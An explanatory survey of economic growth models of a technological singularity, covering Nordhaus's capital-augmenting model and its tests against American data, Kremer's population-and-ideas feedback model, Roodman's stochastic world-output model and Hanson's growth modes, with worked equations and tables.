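# Economic growth models of a technological singularity: alternatives to Nordhaus's capital-augmenting model and how well they fit the data

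## What counts as a singularity, and which facts a model must fit

In economics, a technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which growth accelerates sharply and keeps accelerating, because machines are so good at producing or inventing things that human effort no longer limits the pace. The idea came from outside economics. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine smarter than any person could design an even smarter one, and computer scientists later combined his argument with the falling price of computing. Economists mostly ignored the idea, and their standard models assume that productivity grows at a steady rate.

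In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), William Nordhaus built a growth model in which capital keeps improving and replaces labour. He listed six predictions for an economy on such a path and tested them against American data. Most failed, and he concluded that the singularity was not near. In a blog post, *Failed Singularity Model* (2015), the economist Robin Hanson noted that four of the six predictions had the wrong sign, and that the best estimates of how easily capital replaces labour are lower than the model needs. But he called Nordhaus's model "far from the only possible economic model of a singularity" and asked whether anyone could find another that was concrete, simple and a better fit to the data.

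The challenge is fair, because a bad fit counts only against the assumptions of the model being tested. Nordhaus assumed that all technical progress augments capital and arrives at a constant rate. He mentioned models in which the economy produces its own knowledge, but set them aside as unattractive because they work only if inventive effort avoids diminishing returns. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998) had already sketched an alternative economy with two modes of growth: a familiar slow one in which human impatience limits investment, and a fast one in which only the world's total wealth does. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) has since surveyed many models in a common notation.

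### Three kinds of growth path

The word "singularity" has many uses. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, lists nine, among them an intelligence explosion and a horizon beyond which nobody can predict anything. Economic data bear most directly on the uses that concern growth, and for those one equation does most of the work:

dx/dt = x^(1+ε)

Here x is the size of the economy. Dividing both sides by x gives the growth rate, x^ε, so the exponent ε (epsilon) measures how much faster a bigger economy grows. Multiplying the right-hand side by 0.02 gives answers in calendar years, with an economy of size 1 initially growing at 2% a year.

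With ε = 0, output grows at 2% a year whatever the size of the economy. It follows e^(0.02t) and doubles every 35 years. This exponential growth does not count as accelerating because the percentage rate is constant, even though the yearly additions to output get larger.

With ε = 1, the growth rate is proportional to size, and the solution is x = 1/(1 − 0.02t). The first doubling takes 25 years. By then the economy is growing at 4%, so the next doubling takes 12.5 years, and each one after that takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years, so output reaches infinity in year 50, which is called a finite-time singularity. Any positive ε produces one, but with ε = 0.1 it happens in year 500. With a negative ε, growth slows as the economy gets bigger.

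Unbounded acceleration lies between steady growth and a finite-time singularity. The growth rate rises without limit, but output is finite on every date. A small change to an equation can turn unbounded acceleration into a singularity. Sandberg's overview includes the equation dx/dt = (1 + log x)·x, whose solution, exp(e^t − 1), grows ever faster but never reaches infinity. Squaring the logarithm changes the solution to exp(tan t), which goes to infinity as t approaches π/2. Nordhaus's model produces unbounded acceleration. Trammell and Korinek, in another version of their survey, call this a "Type I growth explosion" and the finite-time singularity "Type II", terms they take from Aghion, Jones and Jones.

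The table gives growth rates for the two worked examples and for an economy whose growth rate doubles every 25 years.

| Path | Year 0 | Year 25 | Year 45 | Year 49 | Year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady exponential (ε = 0) | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Unbounded acceleration | 2% | 4% | 7% | 8% | 32% |
| Finite-time singularity (ε = 1) | 2% | 4% | 20% | 100% | no value after year 50 |

In year 25 both accelerating economies are growing at 4% and have roughly doubled in size, so a statistician working in that year would struggle to tell them apart. The data can therefore help show whether growth is accelerating, but they are much less useful for showing whether output will become infinite in finite time.

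A model's infinity need not be taken literally. Sandberg compares it with the singularities in Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity, which mark where a theory stops applying but do not discredit it elsewhere. In a well-known cautionary case from 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve that reaches infinity in finite time to two thousand years of world population data, and dated the infinity to Friday 13 November 2026. According to David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. The curve had fitted the past well, but it stopped fitting decades before the predicted date.

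Steady growth also has a theoretical problem. The equation produces it only if ε is exactly zero, and any departure leads to either a blow-up or a slowdown. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, finds the same problem in the standard growth model when every input responds to output. Constant positive growth then essentially never occurs unless the modeller assumes it. He concludes that theory explains accelerating growth more easily than constant growth. This is a reason not to treat 2% a year as the natural growth rate, but it doesn't show that growth will accelerate.

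Infinity is not a usable threshold, so writers on the subject pick a growth rate. Nordhaus dates the singularity to when growth passes 20% a year, at which an economy doubles in under four years. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) uses 30% a year for gross world product (the output of all countries together), which is about ten times the present rate and means doubling every two years and eight months. These thresholds are practical, but they don't correspond neatly to the three paths. An economy that jumped once to 30% and stayed there would pass both thresholds without further acceleration. The path with ε = 0.1, which ends in a finite-time singularity, takes 450 years to reach 20%.

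### Production, substitution and shares

Growth models start from a production function, a formula that relates the quantities of inputs to the quantity of output. The simplest is Y = F(K, L), where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, software) and L is labour. Economists usually assume constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling both capital and labour doubles output, and that competitive firms pay for each unit of an input what the last unit adds to output. The capital share is then the fraction of national income that goes to the owners of capital, and workers receive the rest.

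Technical progress can enter the formula in two ways. Capital-augmenting change makes each machine count as more machines, so A·K replaces K. Labour-augmenting change makes each worker count as more workers, so B·L replaces L. The effect of either on output depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how readily firms swap one input for the other when relative prices change. If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of using a machine, firms raise their ratio of machines to workers by σ%. Capital and labour are gross substitutes if σ is above 1 and gross complements if it is below 1, as when each machine needs an operator.

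A small example shows how much σ matters. An economy with the usual constant-σ production function starts with output of 1 and a capital share of one third. The number of machines and workers stays fixed while each machine becomes 10 times as good, then 100 times.

| σ | Output, machines 10 times as good | Capital share | Output, machines 100 times as good | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.43 | 5% | 1.49 | 0.5% |
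| 1 | 2.15 | 33% | 4.64 | 33% |
| 2 | 2.96 | 61% | 16 | 83% |

With σ at 0.5, the second round of improvement adds almost nothing to output. Output can never pass 1.5, however good the machines get, because the number of people to run them is limited, and almost all income goes to those people. With σ at 2, output rises sixteenfold and most of it goes to capital, though workers still end up with four times their original income. The table leaves out reinvestment. Machines are an accumulable input, meaning the economy can use its own output to build more of them, which it cannot do with land or, today, with people. When machines substitute well for workers, the economy can keep turning output into machines that produce more output, without the limited number of workers becoming a bottleneck.

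Labour-augmenting change, by contrast, can raise output without changing the shares of capital and labour, at any σ. For example, if each worker comes to do the work of ten and investment raises the number of machines tenfold, constant returns give ten times the output. Trammell and Korinek credit Hirofumi Uzawa with showing in 1961 that long-run growth of output and wages in this framework needs labour-augmenting progress. That is why textbook models of steady growth rely on it.

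Nearly every test also involves total factor productivity (TFP). TFP growth is the part of output growth that growth in measured capital and labour does not explain. Suppose output and capital each grow by 3% and labour by 1%, with a capital share of one third. Capital then contributes 1 percentage point of output growth and labour about 0.7, leaving about 1.3 points of TFP growth. Economists interpret TFP growth as technical progress, but because it is a residual, it also includes measurement errors.

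### Seven facts

A model of a singularity must be consistent with past economic growth. Seven facts about that growth best distinguish the candidate models.

1. Output per person in the United States has grown at a nearly constant rate, close to 2% a year, for about 150 years.
2. Over the past 10,000 years, by contrast, the growth of world output has accelerated.
3. Capital's share of American income has risen modestly in recent decades.
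4. The real capital-output ratio, meaning the quantity of capital (corrected for quality) per unit of output, has stayed flat or drifted slightly down.
5. The price of computing has collapsed, yet information technology still makes up a small share of the value that the economy adds.
6. Research effort has risen enormously without making growth any faster.
7. Most estimates put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at or below 1.

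These facts are not equally well established. Much of the American growth record rests on national accounts, while the 10,000-year series starts from an estimate that Roodman describes as 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 each. World output certainly grows faster now than it did in antiquity, but it is much harder to tell from such estimates whether growth sped up smoothly or in a few jumps. Nordhaus warns that much of the rise in the capital share may reflect housing or mismeasurement.

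Some of the facts are hard to reconcile. Growth has been steady for 150 years but has accelerated over 10,000, and the two records lead to opposite extrapolations. Davidson, going by the raw data alone, weighs both. He gives the recent record more weight for the near future, because it is better measured, and the long record more weight as the horizon lengthens. The capital share and the estimates of σ conflict more directly. If σ is below 1 and progress mainly improves machines, capital's share should be falling, as in the top row of the second table, but it has been rising. Either σ is higher than most estimates suggest, or something other than better machines is moving the share. This is a problem for Nordhaus's model and for any simple account of how computers have affected the economy so far.

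### What it means to fit better

A model must first get right the direction in which economic variables are moving, a test Nordhaus himself uses. If a model implies that the capital-output ratio should be rising fast, and the ratio is flat, the model is wrong about the present, however well it might predict the future. The test is crude, but a model that fails it is hard to fix by adjusting a parameter.

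A model must also work with parameter values within the range economists have estimated. Hanson's remark about substitution applies here, because Nordhaus ran his simulation with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1.25, and most estimates are lower. A rival model has the same defect if its growth accelerates only when ideas get easier to find, or only when σ is 3.

Models also differ in how many untested assumptions they make, which makes them harder to compare. Davidson finds that a wide range of ordinary growth models predict explosive growth once capital can substitute very effectively for labour. Adding the assumption that such capital will arrive in the future doesn't change how well a model matches the seven facts, because it affects only future growth, so the match is no test of the assumption. A model is better supported when one mechanism explains both the acceleration of the distant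 past and the steady growth of the last 150 years, because the historical record could have contradicted it.

The same distinction limits what we can infer from missing warning signs. If growth is already accelerating toward a singularity, the acceleration should be visible well ahead of time. In the example with ε = 1, growth has doubled to 4% 25 years before the blow-up. But if acceleration depends on machines that do not yet exist, the aggregate data can look ordinary until they do. Davidson accepts the absence of signs in macroeconomic data as a reason to doubt explosive growth within a couple of decades of his writing, but thinks it is little evidence about what comes after.

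## Nordhaus's model: capital that keeps improving and replaces labour

Nordhaus changed the standard growth model so that all technological progress improves capital, mainly computers and software, instead of labour. He drew the idea from the history of computing, in which the cost of a standard computation fell, by his estimate, about 53% a year between 1940 and 2014. Production also needs labour, energy and raw materials, so whether cheap computing leads to fast growth depends on how well information can replace them.

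### One equation, three outcomes

The model starts from the production function

Y = F(AK, L)

where A is how much each machine can do. Strictly, Nordhaus counts only information capital in K and puts every other input into L, so "labour" stands for everything that grows slowly and that better computers leave unchanged.

He adds three assumptions. Labour grows at a constant rate n. The quality of machines, A, grows at a constant rate h, whatever else happens in the economy. And people save a constant fraction s of output and turn it into new machines, while a fraction δ (delta) of the existing machines wears out each year. The number of machines therefore grows like this:

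growth of K = s·Y/K − δ

Output growth is an average of the growth of effective capital, AK, and the growth of labour. The weights are the shares of income that each earns, with α (alpha) as capital's share:

growth of Y = α·(h + growth of K) + (1 − α)·n

Everything now depends on what happens to α as machines improve, and that depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose each worker has 1% more effective capital to work with. By the definition of σ, the price of a unit of effective capital must fall by 1/σ% relative to the wage before firms will use it all. Firms then use 1% more capital at a price 1/σ% lower, so capital income changes by about (1 − 1/σ)% relative to labour income. With a constant σ this gives

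α/(1 − α) = constant × (AK/L)^((σ−1)/σ)

With σ below 1, the exponent is negative. At σ = 0.5 it is −1, so doubling the effective capital per worker halves capital's income relative to labour's. Capital's share falls towards zero, and so does the contribution of better machines to growth. Output eventually grows only as fast as the workforce, so output per person stops growing even though machines are still improving at rate h.

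When σ equals 1, the exponent is zero and α stays constant. Output and the number of machines settle to the same growth rate, n + αh/(1 − α). If the capital share is 35%, machines improve by 10% a year and the workforce is constant, the economy grows at 5.4% a year forever.

With σ above 1, capital's share rises towards 100%. Labour gradually stops mattering, and output becomes nearly proportional to effective capital, so Y is close to c·A·K for some constant c. Output per machine, Y/K, is then c·A, which rises at rate h. Putting this into the equation for the growth of K gives the result that Nordhaus calls surprising:

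growth of Y = h − δ + s·(Y/K)₀·e^(ht)

Here (Y/K)₀ is output per machine at the date when capital's share has come close to 100%, and t counts years from that date. The last term grows exponentially, so the growth rate itself keeps rising. Suppose people save 20% of output, one unit of capital initially yields half a unit of output a year, machines improve by 10% a year and 5% of them wear out each year. Growth then starts at 15% a year. The last term doubles every seven years, so growth reaches 25% after seven years, 45% after fourteen and 85% after twenty-one.

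This result depends on reinvestment as well as easy substitution. If the number of machines were fixed, growth would rise towards h, which is 10% a year in the example, and level off there. Growth keeps rising only because part of the extra output is invested in more machines.

Output nevertheless stays finite at every date. Solving the equation for the capital stock gives

K(t) = K₀·exp[(s·(Y/K)₀/h)·(e^(ht) − 1) − δt]

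which is an exponential of an exponential, much like the curve exp(e^t − 1) from Sandberg's overview. This is unbounded acceleration, and it never becomes a finite-time singularity because h is constant. A bigger economy builds more machines without making them improve any faster.

### How long the take-off takes

To check that the result didn't apply only thousands of years from now, Nordhaus ran a simulation with a constant workforce, machines improving at 10% a year and σ of 1.25. Growth exceeded the range of his chart after about 70 years, and by year 80 wages were growing at 200% a year. The table shows a similar run with some added starting values: a capital share of 35%, a capital stock worth three years of output, saving of 20% and depreciation of 5%.

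| Year | Capital share | Output growth per year | Wage growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 4% | 3% |
| 20 | 48% | 8% | 6% |
| 40 | 65% | 15% | 12% |
| 50 | 75% | 22% | 17% |
| 60 | 85% | 37% | 29% |
| 70 | 93% | 73% | 55% |
| 80 | 99% | 216% | 151% |

The timing is easy to check by hand. With σ at 1.25, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is 0.2. If machines improve by 10% a year and their number grows by about 2.5%, effective capital per worker grows by 12.5%, and the ratio of capital income to labour income grows by a fifth of that, or 2.5% a year. At that rate, the ratio takes about 80 years to rise from 0.54, where capital's share of income is 35%, to 4, where it is 80%. Capital accumulates faster as growth picks up, which shortens the time to between 50 and 60 years in the table. The 80% share matters because it is about where growth in Nordhaus's simulation passes 20% a year, his threshold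 for a singularity.

The 10% rate of improvement is more doubtful than the arithmetic. If K means all capital, a starting share of 35% is about right, but the economy then starts out growing at 4% a year, twice the American rate per person. To start at 2%, machines would have to improve by only about 3.7% a year, and the same hand calculation then gives a wait of about 175 years before any acceleration. If K means information capital alone, 10% a year is more plausible, but a 35% starting share is far too high. With a starting share of, say, 5% of income, the wait is again about 175 years. Nordhaus himself notes that slower growth in effective capital "greatly" lengthens the time to the singularity. One participant in a forum discussion titled *Are we approaching the singularity?* also doubted the model's very high share of information capital, though he didn't think it affected the conclusion.

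Workers do well in absolute terms in this model because wages grow faster and faster, but wages also fall further behind output, and labour's share of income goes to zero. With a constant σ, wages grow at 1/σ times the growth rate of output per worker, which is four-fifths of it when σ is 1.25. Workers' gains therefore depend on σ staying modest. At σ = 5, wages would grow only a fifth as fast as output per worker, and if machines could replace workers perfectly, wages would not rise at all.

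The result also assumes that all workers are alike. Nordhaus considers an economy where information capital is a perfect substitute for unskilled workers but an imperfect one for skilled workers. Unskilled wages then fall in proportion to the price of machines, while skilled wages rise sharply. He compares the losers to the "lightning calculators" of the nineteenth century, who earned a premium for adding columns of figures quickly until machines could do it. He also considers the reverse case, in which computers replace doctors and teachers, and professionals move into the same unskilled work as everyone else, plugging in the machines. That economy ends up much more equal, so the model's implications for inequality among workers depend on which workers the machines replace.

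Nordhaus writes in the 2017 draft that the return on capital and real interest rates fall to zero as growth accelerates, but his equations imply that the return rises. Before depreciation, the return on a unit of capital in his model is α·Y/K, and both α and Y/K rise when σ is above 1. In the run in the table, this return rises from 12% a year at the start to more than 130% in year 60. A sustained rise in real interest rates would therefore be another sign of this kind of singularity, though he does not include it among his tests.

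### The tests against American data

Nordhaus has published the argument in several versions, and his list of tests changed between them. The six supply-side tests of 2015 concerned productivity growth, capital's share of income, the price of capital, the capital-output ratio, the share of information capital in all capital, and wage growth. The draft of January 2017 dropped the tests on capital prices and wages. It added a direct test of whether σ exceeds 1 and a test of whether bad measurement is hiding rapid progress. (He treats substitution in consumer demand separately, because it cannot produce a singularity on its own.)

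The table combines the two lists. The finding on the price of capital comes from a summary by participants in *Are we approaching the singularity?*, and the other figures come from Nordhaus's 2017 draft.

| Prediction | American evidence | List | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth rises | TFP growth peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Both | Fails |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up by nearly 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Both | Passes, but reaches 80% only around 2100 |
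| The capital-output ratio rises ever faster | Fell by 0.2% a year in 2000–12 | Both | Fails |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of capital | Up from about 5% in 1960 to 10% in 2012 | Both | Passes, but the singularity is over 100 years off |
| Capital becomes very cheap | Falls slowly, except for computers | 2015 | Fails |
| Wage growth rises | 2.0% a year in the 1990s, 1.1% in 2000–13 | 2015 | Fails |
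| σ is above 1 | Close to 1, on either side | 2017 | Ambiguous |
| Hidden computing gains raise TFP growth in other industries | No broad acceleration in 1987–2014 | 2017 | Fails |

The model passes two of the six tests in both lists. The four failures in 2015 are the ones Hanson counted in *Failed Singularity Model*. The 2017 list has three failures and an ambiguous result on σ, the parameter the whole model depends on.

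The productivity test is the most direct, because a singularity consists of faster growth. Nordhaus points out that productivity growth could rise for many reasons, so passing the test would not have confirmed his mechanism. Failing it is stronger evidence that the mechanism was not yet affecting the economy.

The capital-output ratio is even stronger evidence against the model. In the simulation, effective capital initially grows 7.6% a year faster than output. The American ratio, which government statisticians adjust for the quality of capital, fell by 0.5% a year from 1960 to 1990, 1.2% a year in the 1990s and 0.2% a year from 2000 to 2012. Information capital did grow faster than output, but the gap in growth rates narrowed, whereas the model requires it to widen. The stock of computers relative to output rose by 21% a year in the 1990s and 6% a year after 2000, while for software the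 rate fell from 10% to 3%.

This failure also weakens the most encouraging test result, that capital's share has lately been rising about as fast as in the early years of the simulation, roughly half a percentage point a year. In the model, the share can rise only if effective capital grows faster than output. With σ at 1.25, a rise in the share from 35% to 40% requires the ratio of effective capital to output to nearly double, but the measured ratio did not rise at all. Either the statistics miss most of the improvement in machines, or something else, such as housing, has been raising capital's share. Nordhaus's figures for the share cover all income other than employees' pay, so they include depreciation and the earnings of the self-employed.

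The date this test gives is also unreliable. If capital's share in the whole economy continues its trend since 2000, rising 0.47 percentage points a year, it will reach 80% in about 2100. Nordhaus gives a margin of 20 years either way, depending on the years used. But the trend since 1990 is only about 0.2 points a year, and at that rate the remaining 40 points would take two centuries. Since 1948, the share has shown hardly any trend. A linear projection also doesn't fit the model, in which the share follows an S-curve. The 2100 estimate suggests that the threshold is far away, but the date itself deserves little weight.

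The share of information capital raises the same difficulty. Intellectual property, which includes software and research, grew from 2.8% of private fixed assets in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012. Information-processing equipment rose from 1.8% to 4.5% by 1990, then fell to 3.7%. When Nordhaus extrapolates the growth of 1960–2012, information capital does not become dominant within a century. The test measures the value of the stock, so if computers become a thousand times as powerful at the same price, the share does not change. This is the right measure for his purpose, because computing can drive the economy only if spending on it grows, which requires the quantity people buy to rise faster than the price falls.

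Measurement error could in principle explain why the data do not fit the model. Hal Varian, the chief economist at Google, argued that a productivity explosion was already under way and that statisticians were missing it. Nordhaus tested this claim by looking outside the computer industry. If airlines buy computers that are much better than the statistics show, their output rises faster than their measured inputs, and the difference appears as TFP growth in air travel. If the measurement error were large, many industries that use computers would show accelerating TFP.

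Nordhaus finds no such pattern in American industries between 1987 and 2014. Computers and electronics stand out, with TFP growth of 7.6% a year, but even there the rate fell from 11.0% before 2000 to 4.5% afterwards. The industries where growth sped up most included data processing, which uses a lot of computing, and fishing, which does not. The test works best where output is easy to measure, as with steel or corn, and less well for finance and health care.

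It also misses benefits that go straight to consumers, such as a better camera in a phone. Consumers bought 23% of the information technology sold in the United States in 2002, and Nordhaus puts their purchases at about 2.5% of GDP. He calculates that even if statisticians understated productivity growth in these products by 10% a year, they would understate it for the whole economy by only 0.025% a year. He seems to have misplaced the decimal point, since 10% of 2.5% is 0.25%. The corrected figure is a quarter of measured TFP growth in 2000–14. But correcting a constant error of that size would raise growth by the same amount every year, and the model needs growth to accelerate.

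Nordhaus published the final version in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* in 2021. In its introduction, reproduced in the blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024), he calls the finding that the singularity is not near a "tentative conclusion" and adds that the tests can give early warning if that changes. The replication files, *Data and Code for: Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2021), include a simulation workbook and an industry productivity data file with the same names as those behind the 2017 draft.

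### What data from before advanced AI could show

The main objection to these tests is that Nordhaus ran them too early. In a forum thread about his paper, one commenter argued that the singularity people worry about begins only when machine intelligence crosses a threshold and starts improving itself. Before then, they wrote, it is "almost by definition invisible in present data". Another commenter expected trends outside AI to provide little evidence about the singularity.

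Nordhaus's own account of AI partly supports the objection. Replying to a reader who saw the singularity as a continuation of past trends, Nordhaus writes that steam and electricity multiplied human work, whereas superintelligent machines would replace human intelligence. Reducing the pilots in an aeroplane from two to one doubles labour productivity, he says, but going from one to none makes it infinite. He also expects that machines able to automate tasks by themselves would do so faster than new tasks for people are created. Both points describe a threshold, which his equations lack because they use the same value of σ and the same rate of improvement before and after superintelligence arrives.

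Nordhaus reasonably answers that the tests were meant to be repeated. The 2017 draft describes them as a "running scoreboard", and he expects the displacement of labour to "flash warning signals" early enough for people to prepare. In his simulation, capital's share and the growth rate climb for decades before growth becomes extreme, because capital has to accumulate before it can dominate production.

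The length of that warning depends on the assumptions, though. Suppose σ is below 1 today and AI one day raises it. Earlier data would not reveal the change in advance. If machines then improve by 10% a year, the hand calculation gives 80 years for capital's share to rise from 35% to 80% at Nordhaus's σ of 1.25, 32 years at a σ of 2, and 16 years if machines become perfect substitutes for people. These are upper limits because they leave out the faster accumulation of capital, and faster improvement in the machines would shorten them further. So even after a sudden breakthrough, the indicators would have time to move before growth became extreme, but the warning might last years instead of decades.

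The failed tests may still be informative about the coming decades. One participant in *Are we approaching the singularity?* argues that acceleration tends to persist, so an economy that has been stagnant for about 40 years will probably stay that way for a while. He estimates that this delays any singularity by at least 20 to 40 years compared with Roodman's long-run extrapolation, and on economic trends alone he would put the chance of one by 2100 below 50%. He also says that Nordhaus relied on a small amount of short-term data and on a model with strong assumptions about technological change. The data are good evidence that improving capital had not set off an acceleration by 2015, but much weaker evidence about technologies that would change σ or h.

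## Population, output and ideas feeding one another

Economic growth accelerated for most of history without computers. In the world output series that Davidson uses, annual growth first passed 0.03% around 5000 BC, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900, so the first tenfold rise took about 6,400 years and the second about 500. Over that span, the steady growth of the last 150 years looks like the exception, and a singularity would resume the earlier acceleration.

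The usual explanation is a feedback loop in which more people have more ideas, better ideas produce more food, and more food supports more people. Technology therefore depends on the size of the economy, whereas in Nordhaus's model machines improve at a rate set outside the model.

### Why more people means faster growth

Michael Kremer, in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), wrote the loop down in two equations. Output depends on technology A, population P and land T:

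Y = A·P^(1−θ)·T^θ

Here θ (theta) is the share of income that goes to landowners. The amount of land never changes, so T can be set to 1, and income per person is

Y/P = A/P^θ

At a given level of technology, more people means less land each and lower incomes. Kremer's population follows the rule of Thomas Malthus: it grows when income is above subsistence and shrinks when income is below. It therefore settles wherever income is back at subsistence. If θ is one third, an invention that doubles A lets the population grow eightfold before everyone is as poor as they were at the start. In growth rates:

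growth of P = (growth of A)/θ

The other equation concerns ideas. Any number of people can use an idea at once, so inventing the plough costs the same whether a thousand farmers use it or a million. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are, then twice as many people produce twice as many inventions:

growth of A = g·P

where g is research productivity per person. Putting the two together gives

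growth of P = (g/θ)·P

The growth rate is proportional to population, which is the case ε = 1 from the earlier discussion of growth paths. The solution is

P(t) = 1/(1/P₀ − (g/θ)·t)

and it reaches infinity at t = θ/(g·P₀). Living standards don't rise at all along the way, because every improvement turns into more people.

To test this, Kremer regressed population growth on the size of the population, using estimates that start in 1 million BC. Each extra billion people went with growth about 0.52 percentage points a year faster. The constant term was close to zero, as the model requires, and population size accounted for 92% of the variation in growth. With that coefficient, a population of P billion should double in 95/P years. The table applies this rule to several dates and compares it with the doublings in Kremer's population series. (The last actual figure runs past the end of his series,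 which stops in 1990.)

| Starting year | Population | Doubling time in the model | Actual doubling time | Model's date for infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 BC | 100 million | 954 years | about 1,100 years | about 1410 |
| 600 | 200 million | 477 years | about 870 years | about 1550 |
| 1500 | 425 million | 225 years | about 290 years | 1949 |
| 1800 | 900 million | 106 years | about 120 years | 2012 |
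| 1920 | 1.8 billion | 53 years | about 50 years | 2025 |
| 1970 | 3.7 billion | 26 years | over 40 years | 2022 |

Doubling times kept shrinking until the middle of the twentieth century, much as the model predicts. The fit is worse in the last column, where the date for infinity moves six centuries later between 500 BC and 1800. The coefficient mostly reflects growth since 1800, when growth rates differed most. Medieval populations grew far too slowly to match it, and small shortfalls add up in an equation like this.

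Kremer also allowed for ideas becoming harder to find. If population is the research effort in the general idea production function, the growth of technology is proportional to P^λ/A^β. Population growth is then proportional to P^(λ−βθ), so the exponent ε is λ − βθ. His estimates of ε range from 0.9 to 1.4, depending on the years and weights he uses. The exponent is positive whenever the research returns ratio r, which is λ/β, exceeds land's share θ. Kremer regards one third as a generous figure for θ, so this condition is weak, and growth could accelerate even if each advance took much more effort than the last.

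Kremer's most inventive evidence compares isolated regions rather than growth rates over time. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from the Old World and from one another. If ideas come in proportion to people, the larger regions should have pulled ahead. By 1500 the Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, which had cities and calendars, and then Australia, whose people were hunter-gatherers. Tasmania lacked even the boomerang and the bone needle, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. Kremer puts the chance of the five regions ranking in this order at random at 1 in 120.

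But five regions are a small sample, and the Old World may have had advantages other than its size. The model also fits the regions' population densities less well than their ranking. Matching the Old World's density in 1500 requires a coefficient about six times as large as the one from the regressions, and the model then predicts 0.06 people per square kilometre in the Americas, compared with an estimate of 0.36 from Kremer's sources. Still, the ranking is hard to explain if technology advances at the same pace everywhere regardless of population.

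### From one doomsday date to a range of dates

Kremer's curve is the one von Foerster and his colleagues fitted in 1960, in which population is inversely proportional to the time left until Friday 13 November 2026. Kremer notes that they were electrical engineers who posited the equation without an economic model and presumably meant the date as a joke. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (October 2026), Li, Gao and colleagues observed that the date was a month away and the world's population was still finite. The equation alone gives no hint of when it will stop working, but Kremer's mechanism depends on people having more children as they get richer, which suggests the curve will stop fitting once they no longer do.

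Roodman applied the same idea to gross world product and added chance. In rough form his equation is

growth of Y = s·Y^B + δ + random shocks

where s·Y^B is growth from reinvested output, δ is depreciation, and B plays the role of ε. A shock has lasting effects, because an epidemic that makes the economy smaller also makes it grow more slowly afterwards. The equation therefore gives a probability distribution for output at each later date. Roodman chose the parameters that make each observation most likely given the one before it. His preferred data run from 10,000 BC to 2019, with one observation per decade after 1950.

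He estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so a doubling of output raises the growth rate by almost half. Most observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of what the fitted model predicts for them. When the model is run forward from output in 2019, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, and the chance that it never explodes is about 1 in 10^69.

That last number depends on the equation being right, so it shouldn't persuade anyone who doubts the equation. When Roodman adds estimates back to 1 million BC, the median date moves to 2041, or to 2060 if he also uses annual data after 1950. Under this last version, humanity in 1 million BC had a 98% chance of never taking off. Roodman thinks survivorship bias could explain the mismatch with history, but he also thinks the model is surely incomplete.

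Recent growth is a more direct problem. From 1960 onwards, each observation falls lower in its predicted distribution than the one before. As a rough estimate that ignores shocks and depreciation, output on a path that explodes in T years grows at a rate of 1/(B·T). In 2019, 28 years before the median date, that rate is about 6.5% a year. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, so growth averaged 3.7% a year. By 2026 the same path implies growth of 8% or 9%, while actual growth is about 3%.

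The forecast has also moved later as data were added. The median date for the explosion is 2031 with data through 2000 and 2047 with data through 2019, so over those nineteen years the predicted wait shortened by only three years.

Critics of this literature sometimes object to its charts, which place dates on a logarithmic scale that counts down to a chosen year such as 2050. This scale stretches out the most recent decades and helps the points line up. The objection does not apply to the estimates of Kremer and Roodman, who relate growth to the size of the population or economy without choosing an end date. The slower growth since 1960 is a problem for their estimates, however the data are plotted.

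The feedback loop does not have to end in infinity either. Roodman describes a 1988 model by Ronald Lee with nearly the same ingredients, in which growth depends on the logarithms of population and technology. At most, growth in Lee's model accelerates without bound. In one of Roodman's own simulations, growth depletes natural resources until, as the explosion approaches, they run out and output falls to zero. He reads the infinities as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest.

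### Smooth acceleration or a few jumps

In 2000, Hanson proposed a different reading of the same history, modelling world output as a sum of exponential terms, each growing at its own constant rate. The faster-growing terms start out much smaller, so each eventually overtakes the slower one before it. The overall growth rate rises during each changeover, then stays constant until the next one. His three main growth modes are hunting, farming and industry, with doubling times of roughly 250,000, 900 and 15 years respectively.

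Kremer's own population table supports the first two figures surprisingly well. Between 1 million BC and 10,000 BC the population doubled about every 200,000 years. Between 4000 BC and 1600 it rose from 7 million to 545 million, doubling about every 890 years. The growth rate shows no upward trend within that farming era, averaging 0.08% a year from 4000 BC to AD 1 and 0.07% from then until 1600. Kremer's equation implies that the growth rate should have risen 78-fold over the whole period, in line with population. Even with an exponent of 0.55 on population, it should have risen elevenfold.

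Defenders of smooth acceleration can point to the bad luck of the Mongol conquests and the Black Death, which both held growth back in the later part of the period. Kremer argues that such shocks average out over long enough spans, but 5,600 years seems long enough for that to have happened. Davidson's milestone of 0.3% growth in 1400 also looks less like part of a trend because it falls in the recovery from the Black Death.

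If acceleration is smooth, the slowdown since 1960 is a departure from the trend that needs an explanation. If history moves in jumps, steady growth within a mode is normal, and the next jump can't be predicted from today's growth rate. According to Roodman, Hanson suggested that the next mode would double output in a matter of days. The rounded doubling times above imply slightly slower growth. Farming was about 280 times as fast as hunting, and industry 60 times as fast as farming. A similar step from industry's 15-year doubling time would give one between three weeks and three months, though two ratios are a weak basis for any forecast.

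Hanson's sum also describes the modes without explaining them. Every term is present from the beginning. Before about 1230, an industrial term that doubles every 15 years and accounts for all of today's output would have been worth less than a cent a year, and it is hard to say what economic activity it would have represented.

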